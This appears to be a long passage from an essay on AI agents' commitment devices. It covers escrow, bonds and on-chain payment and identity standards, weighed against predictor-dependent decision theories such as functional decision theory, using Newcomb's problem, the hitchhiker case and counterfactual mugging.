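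One operator used 337 wallets to make 31.6 million payments to an address it controlled, then returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded them. Such payments cost almost nothing because the facilitator covers the network fee, and they can help a service in public rankings, which place services with many transactions higher. Some linked wallets may belong to a platform that serves real customers and moves money internally, so the 64% is not necessarily fake. At most $20.3 million of the total could be genuine trade, and only $187,861 can be shown to have reached an advertised service outside the payer's group.

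When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on January 1, 2026, daily volume fell by about 684,000 payments, the largest sustained fall in the period. Some of the large groups of wallets shut down at about the same time, so the fee may not explain all of it. Still, the cost condition predicts such a fall when the gain from a payment is close to zero.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) tried to estimate how much of the trade over x402 involves AI agents. By September 2026, x402 had moved $52.7 million across Base, Solana and Polygon. Removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with very few customers left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. Both estimates assume that agents pay varying prices and that wallets repeating one price are ordinary scripts, so they may miss agents that use a single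 service.

### Standards for jobs and identities

The core rules of ERC-8183 require no bond from the provider, so a provider that delivers nothing loses only the fee it might have earned. Optional add-ons called hooks can impose further requirements, which could include a bond. In one example from Crapis and colleagues, a client gives an agent tokens to exchange for another kind, and the agent must deposit the new tokens before it can submit the job as finished. In another, the hook checks that the chosen provider signed a bid at the agreed price.

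The client chooses the hook, and a malicious hook can block approval of the work until the job expires and the client gets its money back. The provider therefore has to inspect the hook as well as the escrow contract.

The Virtuals marketplace, where agents hire one another, also uses escrow, and an agent evaluates the work. The security survey *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) warns that an attacker could register many evaluators to improve its chance of judging its own work.

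A companion standard, ERC-8004, provides three public registries. One gives each agent an identity and points to a file describing its services, and another stores clients' ratings. The third is for independent checks of an agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no confirmed deployment of it by May 2026. The table gives that study's measurements of the first two.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
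|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents had a valid file that listed a service. The rules prevent owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can easily do so from another account. Owners can also sell an agent's identity, which is a token, so a dishonest agent could buy a good record. The registries hold no money, so they can't penalize an agent that breaks a promise.

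| System | What it enforces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| x402, single payment | Payment of the agreed price | Quality and all later conduct |
| x402, batched payments | Payment for requests already made | Quality and future purchases |
| ERC-8183 | Payment or refund, as the evaluator decides | Whether the evaluator is honest |
| ERC-8004 | Who controls an identity | Whether that agent keeps its promises |

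### Who binds whom

The clearest limits on today's agents come from their owners. Grigera Naón describes developers who fund an agent's wallet with an allowance, which the agent can spend without their approval for each purchase. Under x402's usage-based pricing, the buyer authorizes a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. Developers can also cap the deposits for batched payments. BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain services company, writes that Amazon's AgentCore Payments enforces a spending limit for each session.

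Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission in a "mandate", which shows why a payment was authorized, as Splunk's *The Agent Economy: When AIs Pay Each Other* explains. A merchant can use the mandate as evidence that the agent had authority to buy.

Spending limits mainly protect owners from agents that make mistakes or follow malicious instructions. They do little to protect the other party, since an agent with a $50 limit can still break a $40 promise. A limit could strengthen an agent's bargaining position, like the bet in Schelling's house example, but the seller usually can't see the limit and the owner can often raise it immediately.

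There is much less evidence of agents binding themselves. In experiments, language models sign enforceable contracts when researchers offer them, but the usage figures above count payments, registrations and reviews, not bonds. Batched payments do lock up the agent's money, but a developer normally chooses the system and sets the deposit rule, and the agent only makes purchases within that commitment.

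### Barriers to wider use

Fees are a serious barrier for one-cent requests, but they can't explain a lack of bonds on larger jobs. In the earlier example, the total cost was less than a tenth of the gain. Larger jobs need someone to judge the work, and evaluation services are still immature. In the forum discussion of the draft by Crapis and colleagues, the developers of one such service said they were running it on a test network while preparing for an outside audit. They required no stake from evaluators and had replaced a percentage fee with a fixed one for small jobs. A fixed fee makes small jobs worth reviewing for the evaluator, but it can make them too expensive for the client.

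The other party may also be hard to identify. Hodge notes that owners' claims to control an agent's address are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants make none. Even if a seller can find the owner, responsibility could lie, according to Visa, with the person who gave the task, the platform that ran the agent, the model's developer or the merchant. There is no settled procedure for reversing a bad payment after the money has passed through a chain of agents.

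Competing standards add to the work of setting up a deal. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) counts four major payment standards that appeared within a year, each covering a different part of the process. An agent that supports one may still need separate arrangements for identity, escrow and disputes.

Many sellers also have very few customers. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 x402 services for Base in Coinbase's public catalogue, but these shared only 811 payment addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of these had each earned less than $4 in total. Sellers who earn that little have almost nothing to gain from posting a bond.

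## Whether binding devices make predictor-dependent reasoning unnecessary

An agent that can lock a fare, post a bond or sign a contract may not need to think about how its choices relate to other people's predictions. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Whenever an agent would gain from others expecting it to cooperate, it can bind itself before they act on that expectation.
2. A causal reasoner will bind itself in those cases, because binding causes others to treat it better.
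3. The device costs less than the agent gains.
4. The device's terms cover whatever happens.

If all four are true, a causal reasoner loses nothing by ignoring predictions that it can't affect. Cost or poor drafting can defeat the argument. Escrow cost about 7.5 cents in the example where the gain was 1 cent, and under the fish contract, fish went to a restaurant without power. Cheaper and better contracts would reduce both problems, but they would not help an agent that had no chance to bind itself in time or saw no reason to.

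Philosophers have used a similar idea to defend standard decision theories. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational agents get exploited in certain situations simply because they can't bind themselves. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) states the principle behind this: if a theory gives bad results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory. Meacham rejects the principle because an agent with a binding device faces a different decision from an agent without one. A stranded hitchhiker who can't post a bond isn't helped by the fact that a bond would have led to its rescue. It would be unfair to blame any one theory for the hitchhiker's death if hitchhikers died whichever theory they followed, but those who follow some theories are rescued.

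### Whether the agent can bind itself in time

A causal reasoner in the hitchhiker's position with a network connection locks the $1,000 fare, and a predictor-dependent reasoner should do the same. If the driver, who catches 99% of lies, also misjudges 1% of honest agents, an honest agent without a device loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Locking the fare reduces that loss to $1,000.

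Without a connection, a causal reasoner gets a ride only if the driver fails to detect its lie, so it loses $990,000 on average. An evidential reasoner loses the same amount because it wouldn't pay once in the city either. A functional reasoner loses $10,990. An AI agent might still be able to edit its own code so that it would pay, and a causal reasoner would do this if the driver could detect the change. It could also have left a standing offer on a blockchain before the trip, promising $1,000 to anyone who rescued it, but only if it had foreseen being stranded. A causal theorist can say the hitchhiker was unlucky to have no device, while a functional theorist says it only needed to be an agent that pays.

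No commitment device helps in Newcomb's problem if the prediction was made before the agent could use the device. Meacham considers a version in which the predictor predicts the agent's choice before the agent is born. The agent could still sign a pact to take one box, but a causal reasoner would refuse because the pact would cost it $1,000 and could not change what is in the box, so it usually misses the $1,000,000.

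Causal decision theorists usually reply that this predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, not to how the agent decides, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. Neither side identifies a commitment device that the causal reasoner overlooked.

An AI agent's developer can act before the agent can. A developer who used causal reasoning and expected predictors to examine the finished agent would train it to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its whole life. The best design depends on the environment, because someone might also punish agents that use functional decision theory.

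Suppose two companies send copies of one model into separate rooms to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with no messages and no shared blockchain. Each copy could bind itself to cooperate, but the other wouldn't see it. A causal reasoner would lose 1 point by binding itself and gain nothing, so it defects, and each copy gets 1. Copies that use predictor-dependent reasoning cooperate and get 2 each.

This depends on how alike the copies are. If they make the same choice with probability q, an evidential reasoner expects 2q from cooperating and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 75%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and its twin gets nothing. The reasoner then cooperates if q is above 50.05%. Different instructions from the two companies could therefore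 rule out cooperation in the first game but hardly matter in the second. A causal theorist would say that the copies need a contract, as strangers do, while a predictor-dependent theorist would say that sufficiently similar copies can do without one.

The hardest case for binding devices is counterfactual mugging. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a reliable and honest predictor, Omega, that tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid $100 on tails. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for the $100. The agent first hears of the game when Omega tells it that the coin has landed tails, and the two will never meet again.

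In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An agent that knew about the game in advance could commit to this policy by signing a contract under which it would lose $1,000 to a third party if it refused to pay. Nesov's agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed tails, too late to commit before the toss. A causal reasoner keeps its $100, and so does an evidential reasoner, because it already knows the result. A functional reasoner pays if it chooses a policy for both results.

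Paying is harder to defend here than in the hitchhiker's case, because the hitchhiker gets to the city, while the agent that pays Omega gets nothing in return. One reader replied by inventing No-mega, which gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused Omega. If an agent might meet either, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. That reply weakens the case for paying, but it doesn't give a causal reasoner a way to collect from Omega.

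The table gives average results for the hitchhiker and Newcomb cases with a 99% accurate predictor. It assumes identical copies and, for counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor. The last row averages over both outcomes of the coin toss.

| Case | Device that works | Causal reasoner | Functional reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker with a connection | Locked fare or bond | Loses $1,000 | Loses $1,000 |
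| Hitchhiker without a connection | None, unless it can visibly edit itself | Loses $990,000 | Loses $10,990 |
| Newcomb's problem, prediction already made | None | Gains $11,000 | Gains $990,000 |
| Copies that can't communicate | None | Gets 1 | Gets 2 |
| Counterfactual mugging, learned of after the toss | None | Gains nothing | Gains $4,950 |

### Predictions made before the binding

Even an agent that can rewrite its code completely has a causal reason to do so only where the change will have effects. Suppose a causal reasoner rewrites its code at 7:00 and then faces Newcomb's problem with two predictors, one that examined its code at 6:59 and one that examined it at 7:01. The agent has reason to adopt a policy of taking one box from the 7:01 predictor, because that predictor will read the new code and fill the box. The new code can't influence the 6:59 predictor, so the agent has no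 reason to give up that predictor's $1,000.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the successor that a causal reasoner would write for itself. In Newcomb's problem, this successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor, but both boxes if the predictor examined the original agent. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the successor averages $990,000 in the first case and $11,000 in the second, although the boxes on offer are the same.

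A causal reasoner can have good reason to bind itself to taking one box even if it isn't sure that the prediction is still to come. Binding costs it $1,000 if the prediction has already been made and gains it an average of $979,000 if not. If binding is free, it is therefore worthwhile when the chance that the prediction is still to come is more than about 1 in 980. Many causal reasoners that are unsure of the timing would therefore still bind themselves, but those that know the prediction has been made would not.

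Copies have the same problem. If two copies separate at 6:00 and each rewrites itself at 7:00, neither rewrite affects the other copy. Neither copy has a causal reason to become an agent that cooperates with the other, so they still defect against each other.

How much this matters depends on how often others rely on what they learned about an agent before it bound itself. This could be fairly common for AI agents, since a company might test one version of a model, keep a copy, and use it to predict how later versions will behave.

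Meacham points out that binding devices can also help the rivals of causal decision theory. Suppose the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet, but not which team will win the game.

A causal reasoner ignores the prediction and bets on the Yankees, gaining an average of $7 over the ten games. An evidential reasoner bets on the Red Sox whether it hears that it will win or lose, because it prefers winning $2 to winning $1 and losing $1 to losing $2. It loses an average of $7 over the same games. It could avoid this loss, which looks like a serious objection to evidential decision theory, by binding itself to the Yankees before hearing the prediction.

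If losses don't count when binding would have prevented them, this objection to evidential decision theory disappears. But the causal reasoner's loss in Newcomb's problem still counts if the prediction came before the reasoner existed, because it had no chance to bind itself. Defending causal reasoning by appealing to binding devices may therefore strengthen the case for evidential decision theory.

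### The dispute over precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the effort of arranging each binding in advance, but they also argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to perform that act predictably without the binding. They think the correct decision theory should endorse its own use, and they take it as evidence against causal decision theory that a causal reasoner would rather stop being one before it meets its next predictor. Some causal theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way.

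In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz agrees that an agent should bind itself to taking one box if it can do so before the prediction. But Schwarz denies that the agent then rationally decides to take one box, because it has turned its later self into an automaton that carries out a plan, with nothing left to decide.

That describes an agent with rewritten code quite well, but not an agent with a bond. Once in the city, the hitchhiker with a $1,300 bond can still choose whether to pay, and paying has the better expected effects, so both theories recommend it. The philosophical dispute is about an agent that pays with no bond at stake.

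The same disagreement appears in online debates about whether an agent needs anything more than causal reasoning and precommitment. Sceptics point out that someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to do it, whereas locking a phone in a safe with a timer removes the option. Defenders reply that weak resolve is a human problem, and that a program can check a stored list of commitments before any new decision with little more than an if-statement.

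An AI agent could run such a program, but its owner could delete the list, and the list would influence others only if they knew about it. It would also cover only the situations that someone had thought to include. An agent could fill the gaps with a general rule to do whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to. It would then behave much like a functional reasoner, so the precommitment would have become a different way of making decisions.

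### A causal route to one box

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal reasoners should take one box even without a contract. The argument separates an agent's decision from the act that carries it out, and is easiest to see in Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money doesn't depend on whether the person drinks. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm.

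Someone who waits until noon to decide won't drink, because by then drinking would only make them sick. Foreseeing this makes it hard to form the intention to drink. Spohn's solution is to decide before midnight to drink and refuse to reconsider. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Causal reasoning recommends it because $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the agent is already committed to taking one box when the predictor studies it, that commitment causes both the prediction and the later choice, so no effect comes before its cause. Spohn says the whole argument depends on the possibility that the decision has effects besides the act, such as a scanner reading or a facial expression.

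Spohn also admits a weak point, which is that an agent that first hears about the boxes after the prediction must have been committed all along without ever having considered the question. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which someone can hold for years without thinking about it.

This is easier to imagine for an AI agent than for a person. Training may settle how a model will respond to Newcomb's problem long before anyone describes the problem to it, and a predictor could find out by running the model. But then the training, or the disposition it produced, causes the prediction. An agent whose training didn't settle the question can't make up for that by deciding in front of the boxes.

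Schwarz doubts that agents should want this disposition. In a variation called Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only if it thinks the agent would take two boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this variation. If the demon is right, agents that would have taken two boxes in the original problem get $1,001,000, and those that would have taken one get $1,000. Schwarz argues that we can't say which disposition is better without knowing which problem is more likely.

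One reply is that people often reward trustworthiness and seldom reward its opposite. Yudkowsky notes in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* that the driver in the hitchhiker problem needs only ordinary self-interest, unlike the alien in Newcomb's problem. This reply is fairly strong for trade. Some people, such as thieves, want an agent that will betray its client, but far more customers want one that will deliver what they paid for.

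### One general commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026), a post on the forum where much of this work began, proposes renaming these theories. Its author suggests making a "great commitment" now to do, in any later situation, whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how agents should bind their later selves to choices that may be irrational. The author argues that this gives the same practical advice as functional decision theory without requiring anyone to call the strangest choices rational.

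In a case called Bomb*, a predictor, now dead, has left an agent two transparent boxes, and the agent must take one. The right box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The predictor put a live bomb in the left box if it expected the agent to take the right box on seeing a live bomb in the left one. Otherwise, the left box is empty. The predictor is wrong in one case in a trillion trillion. The agent sees a live bomb in the left box.

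An agent that commits to the left box before looking almost certainly avoids the cleaning, at a 1 in 10^24 risk of burning to death. Even if it values its life at $10 billion, the expected loss from that risk is far less than a cent, so it should commit to the left box. The great commitment therefore requires it to take the left box even if it then sees a live bomb inside. As with the fish delivery, keeping to the policy that looked best in advance means accepting an awful result in a rare case.

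A causal reasoner has a reason to make this commitment only for predictions that are still to come. The post's author thinks predictions already made hardly matter for people, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough. This reason is weaker for an AI agent, because someone may have kept a copy of it from before the commitment.

The author doesn't fully accept this framing either, and expects it to fail eventually because questions about what is real can't be avoided. In the comments, Wei Dai, who helped develop these theories, objects to conceding that agents should make their later selves irrational. Dai wants to look first for an account of rationality that lets an agent always do what is rational. The author replies that the framing is mainly meant to start a conversation with people who find functional decision theory absurd.

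In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett thinks predictions and simulations matter more for AI systems than for people, because AI systems are much more likely to have copies and to have code that others can read. Barnett applies causal reasoning to an agent's policy instead of to each act, which requires the agent to ignore some of its own observations. The hitchhiker, for example, has to choose as if it didn't yet know that it had reached the city. Barnett regards this as a virtue in an agent that has to give reliable assurances.

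Under Meacham's own alternative, an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act given its initial beliefs and values, whether or not it had a binding device. Like Barnett's theory and the great commitment, this changes how the agent decides. If an agent needs one of these changes to do well, binding devices alone are not enough.

### Changing what the agent cares about

In his earlier essay, Schwarz suggests building a causal reasoner that cares what happens to others. Suppose such an agent values each unit its twin gets at w units of its own. With the payoffs used here, if the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2w to the agent and defecting is worth 3. If the twin defects, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperating is better in both cases when w is above one half.

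Similarly, a hitchhiker that would give up more than $1,000 to avoid breaking a promise will pay the driver the promised $1,000 in the city. It needs neither a bond nor an unusual decision theory, although the driver still has to recognize that the hitchhiker values keeping promises this much. Schwarz accepts that such an agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks that situation practically never arises.

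The drawback is that the agent also cooperates with a selfish stranger. The stranger gets 3 and the agent gets 0, whereas a selfish predictor-dependent reasoner would have defected and got 1. The company that pays for the agent may not be content with this result, even though the agent may be. A developer could make the agent care only about others that care in return, but the agent would then need a way to recognize them.

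### Prediction inside the devices

If the hitchhiker locks up the fare or posts a bond, the driver has almost nothing left to predict about them. Program games rely mostly on prediction. DUPOC searches for a proof of what the other program will do, and Oesterheld's program runs the other program to find out. But submitting either one is still an ordinary causal act, because it affects how the other program behaves.

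The submitted program can't reason in the same way. Suppose an owner submits a program that works out the other program's move, treats that move as fixed, and chooses the act with the best effects. If the other program is going to cooperate, this one gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it defects. DUPOC therefore finds no proof that this program will cooperate, so DUPOC defects too. Each agent gets 1, whereas two copies of DUPOC would have got 2 each.

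A causal reasoner thus has a good reason to submit a program that cooperates when it can prove that the other program will cooperate. The submitted program behaves much as a predictor-dependent reasoner would, so the agent that plays the game has to reason this way even though its owner doesn't.

This works because the owner acts before anyone reads the program. An AI agent that negotiates for itself may not be able to act that early. If the other side has already read its code when the agent first considers the deal, the agent is in much the same position as one whose predictor has left. If the agents can still sign a smart contract, they avoid the problem, because the contract's terms matter more than what each side has learned about the other.

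### Choosing among contracts

Two copies of an agent that can sign contracts still have to choose which contract to sign. Suppose an equal contract gives each agent 2, and each of two unequal contracts gives one agent 2.4 and the other 1.2. The copies propose contracts simultaneously, and if their proposals differ, each gets 1.

An agent that reasons causally makes the proposal that is best given its beliefs about the other agent. If a copy thinks the other is equally likely to propose the equal contract or to give way and accept 1.2, it expects an average of 1.7 from demanding 2.4 and 1.5 from proposing the equal contract, so it demands 2.4. If both copies reason this way, their proposals don't match and each gets 1.

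A causal reasoner can do better by taking into account that the other agent is a copy. If it concludes that it will demand 2.4, it should expect the copy to demand 2.4 too, which makes giving way the better proposal. If it then concludes that it will give way, demanding 2.4 looks better again. Meacham calls this kind of reversal decision instability. Among proposals that don't involve chance, only the equal contract avoids it, because an agent that expects an equal proposal does best by making one too.

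A predictor-dependent reasoner reaches the equal contract more directly, because it expects its copy to make the same kind of proposal. This advantage is smaller than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a causal reasoner defects however long it thinks about its copy.

Between strangers with different programs, neither way of reasoning settles the choice, so they need a convention such as equal shares.

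### Being readable to others

Predictor-dependent reasoning also requires a predictor that can tell agents apart. An agent that would pay the driver after reaching the city gains nothing from this if the driver can't tell. Suppose half of the agents that the driver meets would pay $1,000, and each trip costs the driver $600. If the driver can't tell which agents would pay, the expected payment is $500, so the driver leaves everyone in the desert. A lie detector that is equally accurate for honest and dishonest agents must be right more than 60% of the time before it is worth picking up the agents that pass.

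If the detector is less accurate than that, an agent that would have paid dies along with those that would have cheated, but a causal reasoner that has already locked up its fare gets a ride.

An AI agent can prove which model it runs, but as with the sales agent earlier, this is weak evidence of which promises it will keep. The proof is also no more practical than escrow for a one-cent purchase. For a larger deal, an agent that wants others to trust it may still do better by posting a bond.

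Predictor-dependent reasoning is most useful where the other side already has good evidence about the agent, as a twin or a reliable predictor does, and where the agent had no chance to sign anything. It may also help when a contract fails to cover an event. In the power cut, the wholesaler could safely wait until Saturday if it knew before noon on Friday that the restaurant would pay for the late fish and return the $600 bond. If the restaurant were a selfish causal reasoner and never expected to deal with the wholesaler again, it would keep the bond. A functional reasoner might return it, because both sides would have wanted this rule when they signed.
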